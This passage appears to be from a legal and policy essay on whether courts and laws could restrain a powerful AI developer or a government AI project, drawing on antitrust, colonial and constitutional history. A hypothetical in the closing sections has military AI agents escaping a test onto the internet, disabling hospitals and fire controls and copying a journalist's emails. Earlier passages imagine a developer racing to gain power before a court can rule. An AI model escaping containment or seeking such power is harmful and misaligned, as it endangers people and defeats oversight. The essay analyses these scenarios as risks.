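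Standard Oil then complied, but its stockholders received shares in all 34 companies, so the same people owned the supposed competitors at first. Rockefeller grew richer as the shares rose. New oilfields and new rivals had already reduced the company's share of refining to about 64%, so it is hard to say how much of the later decline the court caused.

AT&T was about as close to indispensable as any American company. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case against AT&T because the armed forces relied on the company's network. William Baxter, the department's head of antitrust, refused and promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs". After the trial judge declined to dismiss the case, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies in return for release from a 1956 settlement that had kept it out of the computer business.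 The largest break-up since Standard Oil was therefore negotiated, and no court had to impose it on an unwilling company.

Microsoft resisted for longer. In a dispute that preceded the main case, a judge ordered it in December 1997 to stop forcing computer makers to take its web browser along with Windows. Microsoft responded by offering them a choice between an outdated version of Windows and one that did not work properly. In the main case, the same judge ordered the company split in two. An appeals court upheld much of his finding that Microsoft had broken the law but reversed the break-up order, partly because he had held no hearing on remedies and had talked privately to reporters. A new administration then stopped asking for a break-up. Microsoft had to give rivals technical information instead, and it was so slow to produce adequate documents that the court supervised it until 2011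 rather than 2007.

### Google and Meta

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly with contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Mehta refused in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), because Google had not used Chrome to illegally restrain competition. He wrote that a remedy must reflect how strongly the evidence connects the illegal conduct to the company's continued monopoly. He could not attribute all of Google's power to the contracts, because Google had also made a very good search engine.

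Mehta banned exclusive contracts for six years and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. But Google may still pay to be the default. Its exclusive agreements were worth more than $26 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*, and Mehta feared that cutting off the money would cripple some of the companies that received it. Their dependence on Google became a reason not to ban the payments. An AI developer could similarly argue that restricting it would harm the hospitals that run on its models.

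Mehta entered the final judgment on December 5, 2025, and both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to reverse the monopoly finding. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported that the enforcers want the court to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The two sides together asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

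Google's rivals have waited for the data. In May 2026 Mehta refused to pause the data-sharing order because it was still months from taking effect. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reported that nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which competitors would qualify. Google has since told the court that enforcers are demanding measures beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

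In September 2026 a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to break up Google's advertising technology business, which she had found to be an illegal monopoly. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief", because Google must make its products work closely with those of rivals. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argues that neither judge's remedy matches the offence. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, supported the government in both cases. All three recent attempts by federal agencies to break up a major technology company have now failed, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

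The third failure was the FTC's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook. The agency had allowed Facebook to buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In December 2020 it sued to undo both purchases, arguing that they had protected a monopoly in social networking among friends. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the claim because he found that Meta had no monopoly by the time of the trial. The statute lets the FTC seek an injunction only against a current or imminent violation, so a monopoly in 2014 would not have been enough.

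The market changed during the case. Boasberg's first two rulings, in 2021 and 2022, did not mention TikTok, but by 2025 it was Meta's strongest rival. Only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook went to looking at posts from friends. Even with YouTube excluded from the market, Meta's share of users' time was 54%, well below the level at which courts usually find a monopoly. The FTC has appealed.

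A similar delay might not help an AI developer whose lead was growing. By the end of the case, its monopoly would be easier to prove but harder for a court to remedy.

### The East India Company

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on trade with Asia. By 1765 it had conquered Bengal, one of the richest regions in the world, and was collecting taxes there. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers. Its shareholders still met in London, and some of them sat in Parliament.

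Parliament's opportunity came in 1772, when the Company ran out of cash and asked for help. The government lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773. The Act set up a governor-general and council to run Bengal, forbade officials to take gifts, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. It also provided for a Supreme Court in Calcutta, whose judges the Crown would appoint.

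In 1779 the court sent the sheriff's men after the Raja of Cossijurah, a landholder whom a creditor had sued. The governor-general, Warren Hastings, and his council said the court had no power over the Raja, and the Company's troops arrested the sheriff's men. The judges jailed the Company's attorney for contempt, but they had no force to send against its army. In 1781 Parliament settled the dispute largely in the Company's favour by exempting the governor-general and council from the court's jurisdiction for their official acts.

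Ministers in London had more success controlling the East India Company than judges in Calcutta did. Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, a group of ministers and other royal advisers who could read the Company's dispatches and direct its civil and military government. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. The Act also declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation", but Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered huge territories. An exchange of letters with London could take a year, so a war might be over before ministers objected to it. Britain replaced Wellesley in 1805 but kept much of the land he had conquered.

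Parliament also tried to punish Hastings personally. The House of Commons impeached him in 1787 for corruption and for extorting money from Indian rulers. His trial before the House of Lords opened in February 1788, with the politician Edmund Burke leading the prosecution. The Lords heard the case on fewer than 150 days in seven years and acquitted him on every charge in April 1795, a decade after he had left India. His defence cost him about £70,000, and the Company then gave him a pension. The trial may have made later officials more careful, but reforms in the same years, including higher salaries and a stricter ban on private trade, probably did more to reduce corruption.

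Parliament took away the East India Company's powers in stages, mostly when its charter came up for renewal. It ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop all trading in 1833. After much of the Company's Indian army rebelled in 1857, the Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the Company's territory and armed forces to the Crown.

Law restrained the Company through Parliament's control over the charter and the Company's need for money, while judges played little part. The statutes were effective because the British state was stronger than the Company, which relied on the Royal Navy and had its directors and their fortunes in Britain. The state eventually absorbed the Company, but Indians gained no control over their government, because the Crown went on ruling them with an army. Similarly, if a state took over an AI developer with a decisive advantage,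 the developer would no longer threaten the state, but the government would then hold that advantage.

### Chevron in Ecuador

A company can avoid paying a judgment without using force if it has nothing for the court to seize. In 1993 residents of Ecuador's Amazon region sued the oil company Texaco in New York over pollution. Texaco persuaded the American courts that the case belonged in Ecuador, where the residents sued again in 2003, after Chevron had bought Texaco. In 2011 a court in the town of Lago Agrio ordered Chevron to pay about $18 billion, which Ecuador's highest court later cut to $9.5 billion. Chevron had almost no assets left in the country and refused to pay. The plaintiffs tried to collect in Argentina, Brazil and Canada, and failed in all three.

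Chevron had a serious reason for refusing. In 2014 Lewis Kaplan, a federal judge in New York, found that the plaintiffs' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, and his team had obtained the judgment by fraud, promising the Ecuadorian judge $500,000 and writing the decision for him. Kaplan barred Donziger and the plaintiffs' representatives from enforcing the judgment in the United States, and an appeals court upheld his ruling in 2016. Donziger denies the bribery. His supporters point out that the main witness to the alleged bribery received money from Chevron and later admitted that parts of his account were untrue. But Kaplan also relied on other evidence, including passages in the judgment that matched the plaintiffs' unpublished internal documents.

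A country that wants to collect a judgment from a foreign company needs help from courts where the company has property, and those courts can review whether the judgment should be enforced. This review protects defendants from corrupt trials, but it also gives a rich company several more chances to win. Most countries would be in Ecuador's position against a leading AI developer, because they buy access to its models over the internet while its data centres and executives are outside their jurisdiction. They could block the service, but that would not stop the developer from training its next model.

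### Litigation speed and AI progress

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

If the government had sued an AI developer in October 2025 and the case had moved at the pace of the Google search case, the ruling on whether the company had broken the law would come in August 2029 and the final judgment in December 2030, with appeals still to follow. The Standard Oil case took 4.5 years, and even that would give Larkfield time for 18 consecutive ninety-day training runs.

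The index cannot rise above 100%, so its growth in one year is a poor guide to its growth over the next four. It also measures what AI can do, whereas a decisive advantage depends on how far one developer is ahead of the others. But the antitrust cases show how quickly the facts can change. At the trial over Google's liability in 2023, no witness described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. At the hearing on remedies about 18 months later, the first witness put it at the centre of his evidence, and Mehta wrote that its emergence had "changed the course of this case". The appeals court in the Microsoft case had similarly complained in 2001 that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

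Antitrust law moves faster when companies need clearance before they act. Large mergers in the United States require advance notice and a waiting period. When the Justice Department sued on August 31, 2011 to stop AT&T from buying its rival T-Mobile, AT&T dropped the deal after 110 days. Regulators can also be quicker than courts if the legislature has already settled the main questions. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share search data with competitors, including OpenAI, six months after it opened formal proceedings, according to The News International's *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules* (2026). The Commission was applying the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on the largest platforms without requiring proof that they have abused a monopoly. However, the Act took years to pass, and the order only begins the process of compliance.

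### How the comparison could mislead

These cases may make courts look stronger than they would be against a company with a decisive advantage. AT&T had about a million employees when it agreed to the break-up, and state and federal regulators set many of its prices. Standard Oil's owners needed courts to protect their title to refineries and pipelines. Even the East India Company had to ask Parliament for a loan. All three companies lost something by fighting the state, whereas a developer whose AI did most of its work and protected its property might lose very little.

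The cases can also make courts look weaker than they are, because a lawsuit can affect a company whatever the final judgment. The United States sued the computer maker IBM in January 1969 and dropped the case 13 years later without a judgment. But in 1969, partly out of fear of antitrust law, IBM began to sell software separately from its computers, which helped an independent software industry to grow. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the antitrust case against Microsoft had distracted the company and lost it the market for phone software. He has an interest in blaming the government, but Mehta found that Microsoft's failure in mobile had helped Google to dominate search on phones. If Gates is right, the lawsuit weakened Microsoft even though the company was never broken up, and it may have helped Google to gain its monopoly.

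IBM and Microsoft changed their behaviour during litigation because they expected to have to obey the court's decision. A developer that expected to be powerful enough to ignore the judgment by the time it came would have much less reason to change. It might even speed up its work to gain that power before the court ruled.

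## How courts have fared against governments that resist them

When a court rules against a government, the people who would normally enforce the ruling work for that government. Even so, American presidents have nearly always obeyed court orders. *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo 2018) found no record of a president openly defying a federal court order after 1865. But since January 2025, judges have found that the Trump administration violated their orders in more than a thousand cases. Its lawyers usually deny the violation or call it a mistake.

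### From Jackson to Nixon

The best-known story of presidential defiance comes from *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), although the Supreme Court gave the president no order in that case. Georgia had sentenced a missionary, Samuel Worcester, to four years' hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. The Court held that Georgia's laws had no force there and told the state's court to reverse the conviction. President Andrew Jackson supposedly replied, "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it," but the line seems to come from a book published in 1864, long after Jackson's death.

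Georgia, not Jackson, defied the Court by keeping Worcester in prison. Jackson was content to let the state do so until later in 1832, when South Carolina claimed a right to nullify federal tariffs and he needed to keep Georgia from joining it. His allies pressed Georgia's governor to pardon Worcester, who went free in January 1833. The ruling did not save the Cherokee, whom the army drove from their land in 1838.

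President Abraham Lincoln came much closer to open defiance. In May 1861, six weeks into the Civil War, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer whom they suspected of destroying railway bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general responsible to bring Merryman to court. The general refused, because Lincoln had authorised the army to suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's imprisonment before a judge. Taney sent a marshal to Fort McHenry to arrest the general for contempt, but the guards did not let the marshal in. Taney then wrote in *Ex parte Merryman* that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus. Lincoln kept Merryman in custody for several more weeks. Parrillo notes one scholar's argument that Lincoln did not defy a court order, and Taney never ordered him to release Merryman, but the army did refuse Taney's order to bring Merryman to court.

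In April 1952, President Harry Truman had his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful. Two of the four justices Truman had appointed voted against him. Truman obeyed despite the serious consequences for him and returned the mills that day. The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days. The order was formally against Sawyer. Courts usually avoid ordering a president to do anything, because they can stop the subordinates who carry out the policy.

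In Little Rock, Arkansas, the federal executive backed the court. Governor Orval Faubus used the state's National Guard in September 1957 to keep nine Black students out of a high school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. He withdrew the Guard after a judge issued an injunction, but a mob took its place. President Dwight Eisenhower then sent about 1,000 paratroopers and took control of the Guard. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), all nine justices signed an opinion holding that the Court's reading of the Constitution bound state officials. Faubus responded by closing the city's high schools for a year. Even with the army's support, the courts needed two years to get lasting compliance from a state governor.

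Richard Nixon obeyed a court order, which led to his resignation. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that he had to hand over tapes of White House conversations to a prosecutor. Nixon had appointed three of the eight justices. He announced that evening that he would comply, and one of the tapes showed that he had tried to obstruct the investigation of the Watergate burglary. He resigned 16 days after the ruling.

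The record may make courts look more powerful than they are, because judges sometimes avoid rulings they expect the government to defy. In 1942, while the Supreme Court considered whether a military commission could try a group of Nazi saboteurs, Attorney General Francis Biddle told two justices he feared that President Franklin Roosevelt would execute the men whatever the Court did. The Court let the trial continue.

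### Counting disobedience since 2025

Counts of how often the second Trump administration has disobeyed courts range from 31 cases to 1,444, largely because they use different definitions. *Trump administration accused of flouting court rulings in over 50 cases* (Scottish Legal News) summarises a Washington Post review. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports the Associated Press's analysis of lawsuits over policy. Two other sources cover immigrants' challenges to their detention. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records the disobedience the government admitted in New Jersey, and *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) gives the national count by Lawfare, a legal publication.

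| Count | What it includes | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Legal News, from the Washington Post | Lawsuits with accusations that the government defied or frustrated a ruling, to July 2025 | 57 | 165 lawsuits with rulings against the government |
| Thanawala | Policy lawsuits in which a district judge found a violation, over the first 15 months | 31 | About 250 in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the government |
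| Immigration Policy Tracking Project | Violations the government admitted in New Jersey detention cases | 52 | 547 cases |
| Pompilio | Detention cases in which the government did not follow an order, to December 2026 | 1,444 | No total given |

The Post's figure of about 35% is the highest rate, but it is based on accusations. The Associated Press counted only violations that a judge had found, for a rate of about one in eight. In New Jersey, at most 52 of the 547 cases, or 9.5%, involved a violation. Reason (2026) puts the number of violated orders there at 72, which would raise the maximum to 13%.

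Lawfare's total is harder to interpret. Pompilio explains in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* that it includes missed filing deadlines as well as failures to release people, and counts a case once however many orders the government violated in it. Mother Jones (2026) cites a ProPublica analysis that found more than 24,400 detention suits filed since January 2025. Lawfare's 1,444 cases are about 6% of that number, but people have filed more suits since that analysis, and in many suits the judge never issued an order that the government could violate. The total has also grown partly because the search improved. Pompilio's team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to search court records for likely cases, and then had people check each one.

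By any of these counts, the government followed most orders. But former judges and legal scholars told the Associated Press that they could recall at most a few violations over a full four-year term in other recent administrations, including Trump's first.

The White House says it complies with lawful rulings and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. In 15 of the 31 policy lawsuits, a higher court allowed the policy, limited the judge's response to the violation, or both. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told Thanawala that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". Their success on appeal suggests that some orders went too far, but a party normally has to follow an order until a court suspends or reverses it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor has accused her colleagues on the Supreme Court of rewarding noncompliance.

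Much of the resistance has consisted of strained readings of court orders. After Judge William Smith barred the Department of Homeland Security from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement to get disaster relief, the department kept the condition on some grants, saying it would apply only if a higher court overrode him. Smith, whom President George W. Bush had nominated, called this "ham-handed". Judges ordinarily presume that officials act in good faith, but Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026) documents several who have written that, because of such tactics, they can no longer do so. The government may have to produce more evidence in later cases as a result.

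### How contempt works against an official

Suppose a judge orders the head of a federal agency to shut down an AI system, and the system keeps running. The plaintiffs ask the judge to hold the official in contempt, and the judge orders the official to explain why it is still running. Delivering the order is easy, because the official's lawyers receive it through the court's filing system. If the explanation is inadequate, the judge can impose a daily fine or jail the official until the system is off.

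The US Marshals would make the arrest and enforce the fine. The president appoints their director and could press them not to act, even though the U.S. Code requires them to carry out court orders. But deputy marshals are legally protected from dismissal without cause, and calling them off would be a second, more visible act of defiance.

If the marshals refused, a judge could appoint someone else to serve such orders under Rule 4.1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as Democracy Docket's *If the Marshals Go Rogue, Courts Have Other Ways* points out. That person could still meet armed guards, as Taney's marshal did at Fort McHenry. Fining officials personally avoids this problem if a bank will hand over their money. Noll adds that courts could strip officials of legal immunity or impose professional penalties, which would threaten a government lawyer's career.

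Parrillo and his research team identified 82 contempt findings against federal agencies or officials, some of which higher courts later overturned. Apart from three tiny fines that nobody appealed, higher courts or similar bodies blocked judges' attempts to fine agencies, sometimes with only hours to spare. They usually did so on narrow grounds, leaving open whether sovereign immunity forbids such fines. Parrillo concludes that contempt works mainly through shame, because officials belong to professional circles that expect them to obey courts. Shame has less effect on officials whose superiors praise them for resisting a judge.

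Small penalties and summonses have worked quickly in individual cases. In February 2026 Judge Laura Provinzino fined a government lawyer in Minnesota, Matthew Isihara, $500 a day until immigration officials returned a released man's identity documents. It appeared to be the first court-ordered sanction on a federal attorney in Trump's second term, according to Cole and Sneed. The agency showed that it had complied a day later, and Isihara paid nothing. Law & Crime's *'Errors sometimes occur'* reports that the Justice Department has appealed, arguing that a judge cannot fine a lawyer personally out of frustration with the client. A month earlier, another judge had summoned the acting head of the immigration agency over a detainee it had failed to release. The agency freed the detainee within hours, according to Balls and Strikes' *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating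 Court Orders* (2026).

A finding of contempt doesn't always prevent the next violation. In September 2026 Judge Stephanie Gallagher, a Trump appointee, held the administration in contempt for the second time in the same class action, because officials had deported a 19-year-old asylum seeker to El Salvador despite three court orders. She ordered them to bring him back. Lotz (2026) reports in *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation* that the government blamed communication errors.

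The most important contempt case has moved slowly. On March 15, 2025, Judge James Boasberg ordered the administration not to send a group of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador and to turn back any planes already in the air. Two planeloads arrived anyway, and El Salvador held the migrants in a mega-prison for about four months. Boasberg began investigating whether officials had committed criminal contempt. An appeals panel told him to stop in April 2026, and the full appeals court heard the case on September 29, 563 days after his order. Its judges often seemed sceptical of the government's position, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026), but no decision appears to have followed.

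The Justice Department says that it complied with Boasberg's order "as it was best construed" and that prosecutors, not judges, investigate crimes. Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reports that the department told the appeals court Boasberg should refer Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, for contempt and go no further. A referral would normally go to the department itself. If the department declined to prosecute, Boasberg could appoint an outside lawyer, but the president could pardon anyone that lawyer convicted.

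### Protecting one plaintiff at a time

A government has less need to defy a court if the order covers only a few people. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that federal judges probably lack authority to block a policy for everyone in the country. An injunction may go no further than is needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. If a president unlawfully ordered ten AI companies to hand over their models and one company sued and won an injunction, it would generally protect only that company, and the government could keep pressing the other nine unless they sued too. This is the divide-and-rule problem in the coordination model, except that the government doesn't have to disobey a court order.

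The majority's concern in *CASA* was serious, because the country has hundreds of district judges, and opponents of presidents from both parties had learned to look for a friendly one who could halt a national policy alone. The Court also left open other ways to block a policy nationwide. In a class action, a few plaintiffs can represent everyone in the same position, and within two weeks of the ruling a judge in New Hampshire used one to block the policy at issue, Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship. Judges may also still be able to cancel an unlawful regulation.

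In December 2025, Judge Sunshine Sykes in California ruled against the administration's policy of holding immigrants without bond. A senior Justice Department official said the ruling was not binding, and the administration kept denying detainees around the country a chance of release. When Sykes tried to enforce the ruling in February, an appeals court blocked her, finding that she had probably exceeded her authority by requiring bond hearings nationwide. Detainees had to keep suing one by one. Many won, but only after someone had found them a lawyer.

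### Replacing the judges

Hungary and Poland show how a government can weaken its courts by passing laws. Hungary's Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution. It enlarged the Constitutional Court and changed how parliament chose its judges. It also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them within a year. The European Union's top court ruled in November 2012 that this was unlawful age discrimination. By then the government had filled many of their senior posts, and most of the judges did not get their old positions back.

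Poland's Law and Justice party tried something similar in 2018 by lowering the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65, which would have removed more than a third of its judges. This time the EU court issued an emergency order within months, before it had decided the case, and Poland let the judges return. The legal argument was much the same as in Hungary, but the Polish judges still had jobs to return to.

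The party did more lasting damage elsewhere. From 2015 it filled three seats on the Constitutional Tribunal with its own choices instead of the judges the previous parliament had lawfully elected, and the government refused to publish some of the tribunal's rulings. Parliament also began choosing most members of the council that nominates judges. In 2021 the EU court fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping a new disciplinary body that could punish judges for their decisions. Poland refused to pay, but the European Commission already held EU funds owed to Poland and deducted the fines from them, so it didn't need marshals to collect the money.

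Law and Justice lost its majority in the 2023 election, but this did not restore the courts. Presidents allied with the party obstructed the new government's efforts to repair them, and the disputed council had already helped appoint thousands of judges. Removing them all would cast doubt on the cases they had decided. The new government regards the Constitutional Tribunal as unlawfully composed and has itself refused to publish its rulings. After one government captures a court, the next may find it hard to repair the damage without also disregarding judges.

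### Conditions that went with obedience

*Clear orders* were harder for governments to evade. Nixon's spokesman had said that Nixon would obey a "definitive" Supreme Court decision, and it was hard to deny that a unanimous order to hand over particular tapes was definitive. When the Trump administration wrongly deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador in 2025, the Supreme Court agreed that it had to "facilitate" his release but questioned whether a judge could order it to "effectuate" his return. Officials interpreted "facilitate" narrowly, and he came back almost two months after the ruling. But clarity alone isn't enough. Taney's order to produce Merryman was very clear, and the army still disobeyed it.

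A decisive advantage could make it impossible for a judge to check whether even a clear order had been obeyed. Parrillo (2019) finds that a judge's central difficulty with a disobedient agency is learning why it is falling short and whether it could do more. Journalists could see that the planes had landed in El Salvador, but if a government moved a forbidden training run to a secret site, the judge might never find out.

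Divisions among elites also helped the courts. Two of Truman's appointees ruled against him, and senior Republicans told Nixon that too few senators would vote to acquit him. In 1861, by contrast, many of Lincoln's opponents had left Congress when their states seceded. A government with a decisive advantage could divide its opponents or make them depend on it, but it would probably have to do this before they understood how powerful it had become.

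Defying a court was risky because *officials might refuse* to take part. In October 1973 Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was demanding his tapes. The third in line dismissed him, but the public outcry, which the refusals helped to cause, forced Nixon to accept another prosecutor, who won the case over the tapes in the Supreme Court. A government that could replace reluctant officials with AI would not need to find a willing official and would face no public resignations.

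*Upcoming elections* gave a president's party a reason to care about the courts, even though neither Truman nor Nixon was going to run again. But this works only if voters want the government to obey the courts, and Faubus won re-election easily in 1958, the year after he defied a federal court. A decisive advantage might let a government spy on its opponents or flood the country with persuasive propaganda, but American elections are hard to cancel quietly because state and local officials run them on dates fixed by law. A government that expected to gain such an advantage before the next election would have less reason to fear that election.

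## When a government AI project can be sued

If no court can hear a case against a government, the government can avoid judicial constraint without defying a court order. The United States has waived its sovereign immunity through several statutes, each of which covers one kind of claim and has its own exceptions.

Suppose the US Defense Department runs a secret programme, Tidewater, to develop AI agents that can break into foreign military networks. Larkfield, the fictional developer, builds and runs the agents at a data centre in Nevada. During a test, the agents get onto the public internet and shut down a clinic in Toronto and a hospital in Ohio, where two patients die. They also disable the data centre's fire controls, which injures a soldier on duty, and copy an American journalist's emails. Suppose also that all the victims learn who was responsible, although the programme's secrecy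 would make that unlikely.

### Compensation for carelessness

Until 1946, people harmed by careless federal employees usually had to ask Congress to pass a private bill compensating them. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) now lets them sue the United States much as they could sue a private employer. The hospital must first present its claim to the Defense Department within two years and give the department up to six months to respond, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* explains. The Act covers federal employees but not contractors, so the hospital has to show that an official was careless, not just Larkfield's engineers.

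The biggest obstacle to suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act is its exception for discretionary functions. According to Contino and Kuersten (2023), in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, courts ask whether the official had a choice and whether the choice was of a kind that involves public policy. If both answers are yes, the claim fails, even if the official chose badly. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a child who had caught polio from a vaccine could sue because regulators had allegedly licensed it without legally required test data, which they had no discretion to do.

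The hospital's case may therefore depend on how the Defense Department worded its own rules. If a binding rule prohibited testing Tidewater's agents on a machine connected to the internet, an official who ignored it had no discretion to do so, and the claim can go ahead. If the rule required officials to balance security against the need for realistic tests, the claim probably fails. The exception gives agencies a reason to keep their safety rules vague.

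The hospital also can't argue that Tidewater was so dangerous that the government should pay for any harm it caused, even if officials were careful. Private companies sometimes face this kind of strict liability, for example when they use explosives, but in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) the Supreme Court refused to apply it to the United States for damage from a military plane's sonic boom.

The Toronto clinic has no claim under the FTCA, because the Act excludes injuries suffered abroad even if the carelessness happened in the United States. In a case Contino and Kuersten describe, air force officials in California approved a family's move to a base in Spain with inadequate medical facilities, and a baby was injured at birth there. The family sued, but the court dismissed the case because the injury happened in Spain.

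The soldier loses under a rule from *Feres v. United States* (1950), which bars service members from suing over injuries connected with their service. The Court applied it even to a plaintiff who said that an army surgeon had left a towel in his abdomen. Another exception bars claims arising from combat in wartime. It would not normally apply to a test in Nevada, but it might if Tidewater's agents had hit the Ohio hospital while attacking an enemy.

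The Supreme Court rejected one government defence in 2025, in a case about FBI agents who had raided the wrong house. SCOTUSblog's *Martin v. United States* reports that the Court unanimously held that the Constitution's supremacy clause gives the government no defence to an FTCA claim. But the Court also held that a provision allowing suits over assaults and false arrests by federal officers does not override the discretionary-function exception. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Tort Claims Act* argues that courts have stretched this exception beyond what Congress intended, though the institute litigates such cases and is not a neutral source.

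Even a successful claim might not make the next test safer. The United States can pay almost any judgment, and paid about $525 million in FTCA claims in the 2022 financial year. But the money comes from a standing fund, so Tidewater's managers would not normally lose any of their budget.

### An order to stop the tests

The hospital has a better chance if it sues to stop the tests. Since 1976, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) has waived the government's immunity when someone sues a federal agency for something other than money. A judge can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal authority. The U.S. Code (2017) also requires an injunction to identify the officials personally responsible for compliance, so the judge knows whom to hold in contempt.

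The hospital would have to challenge a particular final decision, such as the approval of the next test, because courts do not use the APA to supervise a whole programme. The Act also excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". Donohue (2026) shows in *The National Security Administrative State* that courts usually read this exclusion narrowly. In *Jaffee v. United States* (1979), a man who blamed his cancer on radiation exposure during his military service asked a court to make the government warn others. The exclusion did not apply because the failure to warn had happened in the United States after the Korean War. In 2018 a judge declined to apply it to an alleged decision by officials, made far from any battlefield, to put a journalist on a kill list. The case later failed on other grounds.

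A data centre in Nevada therefore looks like an easy case for the hospital, but if Tidewater's agents were fighting in a war, the government could argue that the machines running them were part of the battlefield. Judges have treated prisoners at Guantánamo Bay as still "in the field", thousands of miles from where soldiers captured them, because their detention served a continuing war.

The president could weaken the hospital's case by approving the tests personally. The president is not an "agency", so the APA's ban on arbitrary decisions does not apply when the president gives the final approval. A judge could still decide whether the Constitution or a statute gave the president the power to act, and could issue an order against the defence secretary, as the Supreme Court did with the commerce secretary in the steel seizure case. But if a statute leaves the decision to the president's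 judgement, courts generally will not review how well the president used it.

### Damages for breaking the Constitution

The journalist complains that the government searched her emails without a warrant, violating the Fourth Amendment. In 1804 she might have sued the responsible officer. That year, in *Little v. Barreme*, the Supreme Court made a navy captain pay for seizing a Danish ship, even though he had followed orders, because the orders went beyond what Congress had authorised. Congress has since shielded federal employees from most ordinary claims over their work. It has never passed a general law letting people claim damages from federal officials who violate the Constitution, though an 1871 statute allows such claims against state officials.

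The U.S. Supreme Court partly filled this gap in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), which let a man seek damages from federal narcotics agents over an illegal search. The Court approved two more kinds of claim, in 1979 and 1980, and none since. In *Goldey v. Fields* (2025), it said it had refused more than ten times to allow other kinds, and it rejected a claim by a prisoner who said guards had beaten him.

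A court now asks whether a case differs meaningfully from the three the Supreme Court has approved. If it does, the claim fails if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide whether to allow it. The journalist's case is about a search, like *Bivens*, but it involves an AI programme for military intelligence rather than a drugs raid on an apartment. National security concerns alone would probably defeat her claim. Justice Sotomayor (2022), in the minority in *Egbert v. Boule*, accused the majority of stretching such concerns "beyond recognition" to protect a border agent accused of assaulting an innkeeper. The *Nielsen v. Watanabe Amicus Brief* (2026) quotes the Court as saying that it has "virtually eliminated" the practice of creating these claims.

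The journalist could still ask for an injunction against further searches, but she would need evidence that the government was likely to search her emails again.

### Larkfield as a contractor

The Ohio hospital might do better to sue Larkfield, because working for the government does not by itself give a company the government's immunity. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), a private prison company claimed immunity from a suit over paying immigration detainees $1 a day. The Supreme Court said that sovereign immunity "belongs alone to the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*. A contractor that followed valid government instructions may have a defence, but it may have to go to trial to establish it. The United States supported the detainees rather than its own contractor, according to FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape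 Hatch*.

For military equipment, the defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The Court held that the manufacturer was protected if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the manufacturer had warned the government of any dangers known to the manufacturer but not to the government.

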